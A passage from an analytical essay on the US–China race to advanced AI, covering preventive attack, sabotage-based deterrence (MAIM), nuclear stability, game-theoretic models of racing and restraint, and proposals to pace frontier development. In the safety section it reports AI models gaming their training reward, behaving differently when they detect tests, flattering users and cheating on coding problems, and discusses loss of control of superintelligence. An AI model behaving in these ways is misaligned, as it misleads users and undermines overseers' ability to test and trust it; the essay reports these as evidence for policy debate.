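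Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined how likely this is. They did not try to forecast the technology. They asked what rapid progress towards AGI would mean politically, drew up a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, and applied it to three scenarios. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes the variables from RAND's published study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). They are:

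- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think that war with the rival, or excessive demands from it, will come anyway.

Some invented numbers illustrate how these variables interact. Suppose a general war counts as a loss of 100, and a strike on a rival's data centres has a 20% chance of starting one. If it doesn't, the strike has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project, or 5% if the rival has spread out and hardened its data centres.

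| What the leader believes | Chance that the strike works | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's AGI would do modest harm | 50% | 10 | 24 |
| A rival's AGI would be close to fatal | 50% | 80 | 52 |
| A rival's AGI would be close to fatal | 5% | 80 | 81 |

The top two rows differ only in what the leader believes about the technology, but that difference is enough to make a reckless strike look sensible. The RAND study similarly found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

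Those beliefs are almost exactly the dominance doctrine, so an American official who persuades Beijing that the doctrine is true also gives it a motive to attack. Clark sees a similar risk in advising governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to fight over it. The study's suggested remedy, illustrated in the bottom row of the table, is to build dispersed, hardened data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

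Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. "Low" is a judgement, because three scenarios are not enough to calculate a probability.

Their more useful finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This complicates the case for racing, because the temptation to attack may be greatest after a state has won the race. The dominance doctrine already allows for the winner shutting down every other AI programme, by force if necessary.

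Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either government starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Policymakers' disbelief is also a weaker safeguard against war now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI at their summits.

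Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the 2025 volume, suggests another reason China might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let American laboratories reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to learn from. American laboratories have good reasons to protect their models from theft, but if Mueller is right, better security would also make war more likely because China would be less willing to wait.

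### Power that nobody can count

Countries are more likely to fight when both expect to win. If they agreed on who was stronger, the weaker one would usually do better to make concessions than to fight. Rendall and colleagues think AI will make it harder for countries to agree on who is stronger. Tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Secret cyberattacks add to the problem because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

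Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also wrote for the RAND volume, notes that a general who suspects an enemy has penetrated his networks cannot be confident that any complicated operation will work. He thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides share it.

Kreps accepts that uncertainty is the main danger, and for that reason thinks reaching AGI sooner could be safer. In her view, the riskiest time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is. She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example by tracing the economic effects of sanctions or estimating whether a blockade would lead to fighting. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move, even while distrusting each other's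 intentions.

Kreps's argument gives little support to an unrestrained race, because it assumes "a moderate level of transparency". Governments and companies would need to see one another's test results, the scale of their training runs and other signs of progress, but a race gives them reasons to hide these things. Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos also shows that outsiders may be unable to test the most capable model.

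Kreps's main historical example is difficult to reconcile with her conclusion. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty that led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the atomic bomb arrived at the start of that period, so the uncertainty came after the breakthrough. It eased as the two sides learned to live with the weapon and began to talk. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If it comes within a decade, as many experts now expect, a race could shorten the wait by much less.

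### Fear for nuclear forces

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack as long as enough of them would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. A government that expected a rival to gain either ability could decide to use its weapons before it lost them.

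Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do either. To disarm China or Russia, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time, with no chance to rehearse under real conditions. AI could improve the plan, but it couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success.

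The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It can move its launchers at random, so that no machine can predict where they will go without information about how the moves are chosen.

Missile defence has similar weaknesses. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. Even a perfect defence would stop only missiles, and Fearon suggests that a determined country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into ports in underwater drones.

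If Fearon is right, coming second in AI is much less dangerous than the case for racing implies. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and no hope of matching American technology. Its nuclear weapons still make an invasion far too dangerous, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a much stronger opponent.

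This undermines the part of the fourth premise that treats defeat as permanent subjection, but it does not mean a race is safe. Fearon does not rule out other dangers, including terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. Several of his countermeasures are also alarming. If rivals hid nuclear devices in each other's cities, deterrence might survive, but many more things could go wrong.

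A country might also be vulnerable for a while if its rival's AI improved very quickly, because new submarines and launchers take years to build. Fearon would reply that the attacker also needs factories, trained people and thousands of practical decisions to turn an AI's idea into a weapon. That is convincing for missile defences, which need a lot of hardware, but less so for cyberattacks on command systems, where the weapon is mostly software. Against those attacks, Fearon relies on careful isolation and encryption.

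Mueller points out that even if Fearon is right about the technology, a leader who wrongly expects a disarming strike may still order an attack. Fearon doubts that anyone would launch a planned first strike for this reason. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. A race makes such fears more likely, especially if American officials keep promising dominance.

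### Less time to decide

Automated trading helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND volume, fears a military equivalent he calls a flash war, in which one side's automated system reacts to an apparent threat, the other side's system reacts to that, and serious fighting begins before anyone understands what has happened. A hotline would be too slow unless the two governments had prepared for such a case.

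Rendall and colleagues worry that faster warfare will tempt governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that was losing ground might want a similar system, despite recent assurances from several governments, including an understanding between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons. Enemies can also trick today's models with carefully designed inputs, and an officer in a hurry may trust a machine's advice too much.

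Others think the danger lies mainly with people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident. Leaders have usually had time to step back from a false alarm or a clash between patrols, and those who went to war chose to. That record is reassuring about human decisions, but it includes no case in which both sides let software decide when to fire. Brundage worries that automation would remove the time leaders have had to step back.

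Armed forces would automate even without a race to AGI, because a faster weapon often beats a slower one. The race affects how much testing they do first. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for putting new models into service makes it more likely that a poorly tested system will be in use when a crisis begins.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

The United States and China could already go to war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims and where the company TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. The more both governments think AI will decide their future, the more each has at stake in Taiwan.

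In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a post from March 2025, Robert Wright argues that American export controls have made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. He reasons that an invasion would probably put Taiwan's chip factories out of action. This gave China a reason not to invade while it could buy their best chips, but the controls removed most of that reason. He adds that if the United States seemed close to AGI, disabling the factories could become a Chinese goal in itself, because the loss would hurt America more than China.

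The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is unclear. China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and an invasion would risk war with the United States, a trade collapse and a military disaster whether or not China could buy advanced AI chips. Trump's approval of H200 sales to China has since restored part of the incentive Wright described. Withholding advanced chips from China adds some danger to Taiwan, but selling them could help China improve its armed forces.

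AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon, who is not very worried about nuclear deterrence, thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He expects AI to favour defenders overall, because an invading force has to expose itself as it moves. But whichever side adopts the technology first could have the advantage, at least until the other catches up.

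### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the fear of attack to keep the peace. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War.

Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate, if necessary, to physical strikes on data centres. This expectation deters states from making the bid. The proposal is an alternative to a national rush for superintelligence, though its authors still supported restrictions on China's chip imports. They also meant MAIM partly as a description of the position the great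 powers were already in, because they thought AI projects were relatively easy to sabotage.

Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, in peacetime, to stop something that may not happen. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat to retaliate after an attack, when a state has already suffered terrible harm and has little left to lose. MAIM's threat can keep the peace only if four conditions hold.

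Each side has to see what the other is doing. Satellites can find large data centres, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger showed, but they cannot reveal what the computers inside are working on. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Beijing probably also has better intelligence than Washington, because American laboratories have weak security and Washington lost a spy network in China. Beijing might therefore see an American breakthrough coming, while Washington would have to guess about a Chinese one.

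Sabotage also has to work. The RAND essay argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a demanding test, since a delay of a few months might be enough to stop a rival from getting far ahead, and a handful of very large sites hold much of the most useful compute. Data centres can be attacked, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and destroying a building does not destroy what its engineers have learned. A country that expects sabotage will also spread out and harden its sites.

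MAIM conflicts directly with the RAND study's remedy for preventive war. The study recommends strong, scattered data centres because they make an attack less tempting, but MAIM deters a bid for dominance only if an attack would succeed, so a government cannot fully follow both.

MAIM also requires each government to know what would provoke the other to attack. AI improves continuously, so there is no obvious moment at which an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance. Even recursive self-improvement may not work as a red line, since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026 and no country attacked in response. Wright fears that Americans would misjudge Chinese red lines in any case. He thinks the United States has historically been very bad at understanding what frightens other governments, and he suspects that Beijing finds the chip restrictions far more threatening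 than Washington realises.

The last condition is that sabotage must not lead to a larger war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers because a Chinese data centre might be used for AGI, according to 蕃新聞. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls a similar problem from the 1950s. Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that all-out nuclear war was too risky to be a credible threat, and Washington later developed smaller military options. MAIM's cyberattacks are also a smaller option, and a more believable threat than missile strikes. But the victim may not know who was responsible, and Mueller notes that deterrence by punishment depends on knowing whom to punish. A government could blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

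These objections count more against the claim that MAIM would keep the peace than against the prediction that governments will try sabotage, because a cyberattack can be cheap enough to attempt even with a small chance of success. The two countries could end up constantly interfering with each other in deniable ways, with neither fully deterred. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory, as strategists did early in the nuclear age, to model the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. It treats each country as a single player, which is a poor fit for a race that private companies largely run.

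MAIM could also encourage the haste it is meant to prevent. A government that believes superintelligence would protect it from sabotage has a reason to build it before its rivals act. It would then want to work secretly and quickly, both of which would make its rivals more nervous.

Another RAND proposal would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster however fast AGI arrives. They want a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Washington could begin without China's consent and without deciding whether to speed up or slow down. It would cost money, and duplicate sites and tighter security would slow research. Supporters of racing who reject these measures have to explain why a rival frightened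 enough to attack would spare an unprotected US AI industry.

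## Whether racing sacrifices safety

A race could also end in disaster without a war. Rivals who fear coming second have a reason to cut safety work, and if they cut too much, one of them could build an AI that nobody can control. Pete Hegseth's version of the fourth premise does not account for this, because it treats imperfect alignment as a risk that the race does not affect.

Developers train modern AI partly by rewarding it for results they like, and capable models often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Developers can see what a model does but mostly can't tell why. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. These problems make it slow to check that a model is safe, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for that work. They also expect more secrecy and less cooperation between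 American and Chinese researchers.

Even careful developers disagree about what is safe. If ten laboratories could each build a risky system and nine decline, the tenth decides the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of those programmes could pay for a frontier model today, so the problem is smaller than the number of programmes suggests.

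### Signs of corner-cutting

In his essay for the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives evidence that racing sacrifices safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy stating that the company might relax its safeguards if its rivals did. Companies had also cut the time they gave outsiders to test a new model. By 2025 outsiders had between a few days and a few weeks, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. RAND researchers also thought the companies were years away from being able to keep out a sophisticated state attacker, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

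Brundage accepts that tests have become shorter partly because companies have become better at testing. But he argues that if this were the only reason, companies would be fixing more of their models' known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems.

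This evidence suggests that racing sacrifices safety but does not prove it. A developer that takes its time can also miss faults, and a policy that allows weaker safeguards does not prove that anyone has weakened them. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 showed that a leading laboratory can lose control of its own AI, but not that haste was the cause.

Brundage expects corner-cutting to become more dangerous as AI improves. The best argument for a model's safety has been that it isn't capable enough to do much harm, and he thinks this argument won't hold much longer. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

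Sarah Kreps thinks reaching AGI sooner could be safer, because slow, secretive development could produce a patchwork of systems that fall just short of AGI, each with its own unpredictable faults. She also thinks armed forces should start testing advanced AI early, so that they learn how it fails before they depend on it in a crisis. That is an argument for more testing, but the shrinking test periods suggest that competition has led to less.

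### A model of the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that most later work on whether racing sacrifices safety starts from.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Skipping precautions can therefore let a mediocre team win, though a very capable team can win while being careful. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

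Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high *e*, even if it does not hate its rivals.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that trims its safety a little gains a slightly better chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

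s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses µ = 1, so that the largest possible gap in capability equals the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
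| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Extra rivals usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than recklessness for winning. In that case, only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

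The surprising result is that information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. This is a problem for Kreps, who wants rivals to see more of each other's progress. Openness might make war less likely but corner-cutting more likely, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

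The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that somebody always builds the AI, that teams cannot agree to stop, and that a careful developer gains no customers from being trusted. It explains why competition could erode safety, but does not measure how much competition has eroded it.

### Two governments choose

Government decisions are easier to study with a simpler game. The one below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

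In a simple model, the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. Each country values winning at 100, joint restraint at 60, losing at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If either country races, a catastrophe happens with probability *r*. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| Chance of catastrophe (r) | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
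|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 54 | 18 |
| 30% | 60 | 70 | 42 | 14 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of 100(1 − *r*), which is more than the 60 from mutual restraint only if *r*, the risk of catastrophe, is below 40%. Below that level, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Above 40%, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. If a catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 20%.

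Holding back can be a government's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. With *r* at 50% and a catastrophe valued at 0, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than about 67%. If a catastrophe is valued at −100, a 25% chance is enough. The more a government fears the outcome of a race, the less assurance it needs, though it still needs some.

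Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, found a more general version of this threshold. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops from a half to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

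(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose again that winning is worth 100 and losing 20, and that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the added danger reduces the expected value by less than 16, both countries accelerate. If it reduces it by more, joint restraint and a race are both stable, because once both countries have chosen the same course, neither gains by changing it alone.

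Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably still far off and the careful pace earns good returns in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, those returns matter less and the final prize matters more, so a race that countries could have avoided ten years before AGI may be much harder to stop in the last year. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if it can detect the cheating.

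The report assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that governments direct their companies, and that both countries see the same risks. If instead Washington thought a race had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and Beijing thought 5%, Beijing might race even if it trusted Washington completely. Root extends this kind of analysis to risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

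The game also assumes that both countries bear the full danger even if only one of them accelerates, so restraint by one country achieves nothing. Supporters of racing similarly argue that a Chinese laboratory in a hurry could have the accident that an American one avoided. But one country's caution might well reduce the danger. If it halved the chance of catastrophe in the illustrative game, holding back against a racing rival would be the better choice when *r* was above 80%, or above 40% with a catastrophe valued at −100. Those thresholds are high, so even then the game gives little support to one country slowing down alone.

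### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model centred on the harm from losing control. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. It varies how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the path to superintelligence is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe victory.

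They find four possible situations:

- If both countries fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If neither fears it enough, both race.
- In between, both would rather pause together than race, but each has to trust the other.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the one behind races, because racing is the follower's best chance of catching up.

In the model's baseline case, the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. A joint pause then becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if its rival kept racing. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting does less to secure victory.

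The pause in these equations is milder than the paper's term "moratorium" suggests. When both countries pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence first, but more slowly and without risk. The result therefore supports taking the time to make superintelligence safe more than it supports never building it.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, when countries were setting up AI safety institutes and President Biden had issued the safety order that Trump later rescinded. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This is a reason to read their optimism about politics with some care, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

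The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 of them, 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. At a risk of 15%, joint restraint in the illustrative game is stable only if a catastrophe is worth less than about −167. At 5%, the threshold is −700. Someone thinking about the end of humanity could easily accept those numbers. An official who regards Chinese dominance as nearly that bad would not, because they would also value losing the race at far less than 20.

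The surveys measured how dangerous respondents think advanced AI is, but a government choosing between racing and restraint needs to know how much danger the race adds. If careful development carried a 12% risk and hurried development 15%, for example, the race would add only three percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of this difference, and Hegseth's confident comparison and his critics' arguments depend equally on it.

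### Would rational countries hold back?

Without estimating the risk, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that if they are right, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. The loss would be worse because a system that can defeat a superpower could also defeat the country that built it. It would also be more likely, because the first system would have such an advantage only if AI improved extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on one version might then fail on a far more capable one, with almost no time to invent new methods.

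This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that superintelligence would be all-powerful and that imperfect alignment is a tolerable risk. It does not apply to people who doubt that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but they have less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. They imply in the text that a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps these last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

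Some argue that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to create a trust dilemma, but it may not be. In an illustrative game with a 10% risk of disaster, both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each would still rather win alone, which is worth 90 to it, than share in joint restraint, which is worth 60. The danger has to outweigh the whole benefit of winning, and a government convinced that victory means permanent safety will set that benefit very high.

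Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the 20% is not fixed, because mutual restraint could lower it. If a dependable agreement brought it below 10%, the same government would hold back. The case for building also depends on treating subjection to China as no better than extinction. If subjection were less than half as bad, and China were sure to keep control of its system, the United States would again do better to wait.

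*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the claim that both sides are trapped. It traces the claim to the common argument that if we don't build advanced AI, they will, where "they" might be China, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people see the danger of misaligned AI as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, only a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down at the most dangerous moment, when AI has begun to improve itself, and use part of its lead to work on alignment. He also expected Washington to use its lead to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

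The models support this argument more than critics of racing usually acknowledge. Armstrong and colleagues find that when everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to complete safety. Within that limit, doubling the lead doubles the team's safety. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a country far ahead may choose to pause even while its rival races.

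In both models, however, the leader starts out more capable rather than getting ahead by skipping tests, so the result supports having a lead but not gaining one by any means. The American lead is also small. If it is six months, as Jake Sullivan estimated in October, it allows at most six months of extra alignment work before China catches up. Nobody knows whether that would be enough time to understand systems that are changing faster than ever.

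Katzke and Futerman doubt that a comfortable lead could last, because China might attack if it saw that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think China would refrain only if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close the Americans were, or thought it could still win the race. They find only the last plausible, and it would mean the race was so close that neither side had time to spare. But their list omits the simplest reason for China not to attack, that it could lose a nuclear war. A lead might therefore last longer than they expect, though with some risk of war.

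Rendall and colleagues question whether Washington would use its lead to improve safety even if it could. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. In early 2025 its cost-cutting drive targeted recently hired officials, and so dismissed most federal employees who worked on AI, including those working on AI safety. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to race hard and then choose to stop when its advantage is greatest. An administration that treats safety tests as obstacles throughout the race would have to change its approach suddenly to do that.

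Winning might also be worth less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a system powerful enough to dominate China would have the same power over other Americans, and that Congress and the courts might be unable to restrain them. If that danger reduces the value of winning from 100 to 80 in the illustrative game, the threshold for preferring joint restraint falls from 40% to 25%.

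Dung (2025) combines these objections in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing makes nuclear instability and failed alignment more likely, and that the winner would not obviously dominate the losers. The main benefit of racing is to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but an agreement to hold back, or carefully designed deterrence, could do that too. Dung concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest. That is too strong if China would refuse any agreement, because the alternative to racing would then be unilateral restraint, which does badly in most of these games. Dung also co-wrote the Roussel and Rendall papers, so the three are closer to one developing argument than to three independent findings.

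A country that keeps racing can still make the other side's accidents less likely. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some alignment research also makes AI more useful, and a government that thinks it is in a race will hesitate to share it.

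### The rivals at home

Almost all the evidence of corner-cutting is about companies. Brundage blames shorter testing on competition between them, and most of their strongest rivals are American. When Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the company's AI staff that 60 hours a week was the right amount to work to win the race to AGI, OpenAI was a much more immediate threat to Google than any laboratory in China.

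In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose rivalry Martin compares to a prisoner's dilemma, were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Investors who pay such prices would expect rapid growth even if China had no AI industry.

AI companies are probably rushing more because of competition with each other than with China. Competition with China better explains why the government has not restrained them. The executives who asked for a slower pace in September could not enforce one on each other. Congress could, but its leaders answered that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

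Even if the United States is six months ahead of China, a company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may fall behind an American competitor within weeks. No single company can therefore use the national lead to make time for safety. A law requiring the same tests of every American laboratory would let them all use that time, and it would not need China's consent.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much a common testing rule might reduce the danger. With four American companies and one Chinese laboratory as five fully hostile teams, none of which knows its own or the others' capability, the chance of disaster in the model is 80%. If the four American companies acted as one team, it would be 50%. A common testing rule would not unite them so completely, and it would use up part of the lead over China. But it would remove some of the pressure to skimp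 on safety, and the remaining danger would still give Washington a reason to talk to Beijing.

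## Slowing down together: pacing, moratoriums and bans

A common testing rule for American laboratories would use up part of the US lead over China, so it can add only as much time as the lead allows. Gaining more time would require slowing China down too, by agreement or by pressure. The mildest proposals of this kind would add a few months to AI development, and the strictest would ban superintelligence.

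### What Amodei asks for

Dario Amodei took the term "pacing" from the open letter by laboratory employees, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed by the day after it appeared, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses it to mean building AI at a rate that leaves time to make it safe. Companies would go on training new models, but they would take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He sets out three steps:

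1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and inspect the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

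Anthropic has committed to the first step whatever its rivals do, and Amodei wants governments to require it of them. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

The second step is harder, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Leicht and Singer add that the industry has not settled what it would agree to. A limit could apply to what models can do, to the compute used to develop them, or to how a company divides its resources between serving today's models and building new ones. These limits could have very different effects. A company could respect a cap on research compute and still discover a method that makes its next model far more capable.

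Amodei's third step is the vaguest, and he attaches the most difficult conditions to it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. China would therefore lose compute now in return for a possible agreement later. Stan quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. That describes the plan fairly, but Amodei would reply that America can slow down safely only because it has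 a lead.

### Why he changed his mind

Eight months earlier, Amodei had thought a slowdown was untenable. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as quickly, and that if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. By June he was writing about how badly governments were keeping up, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

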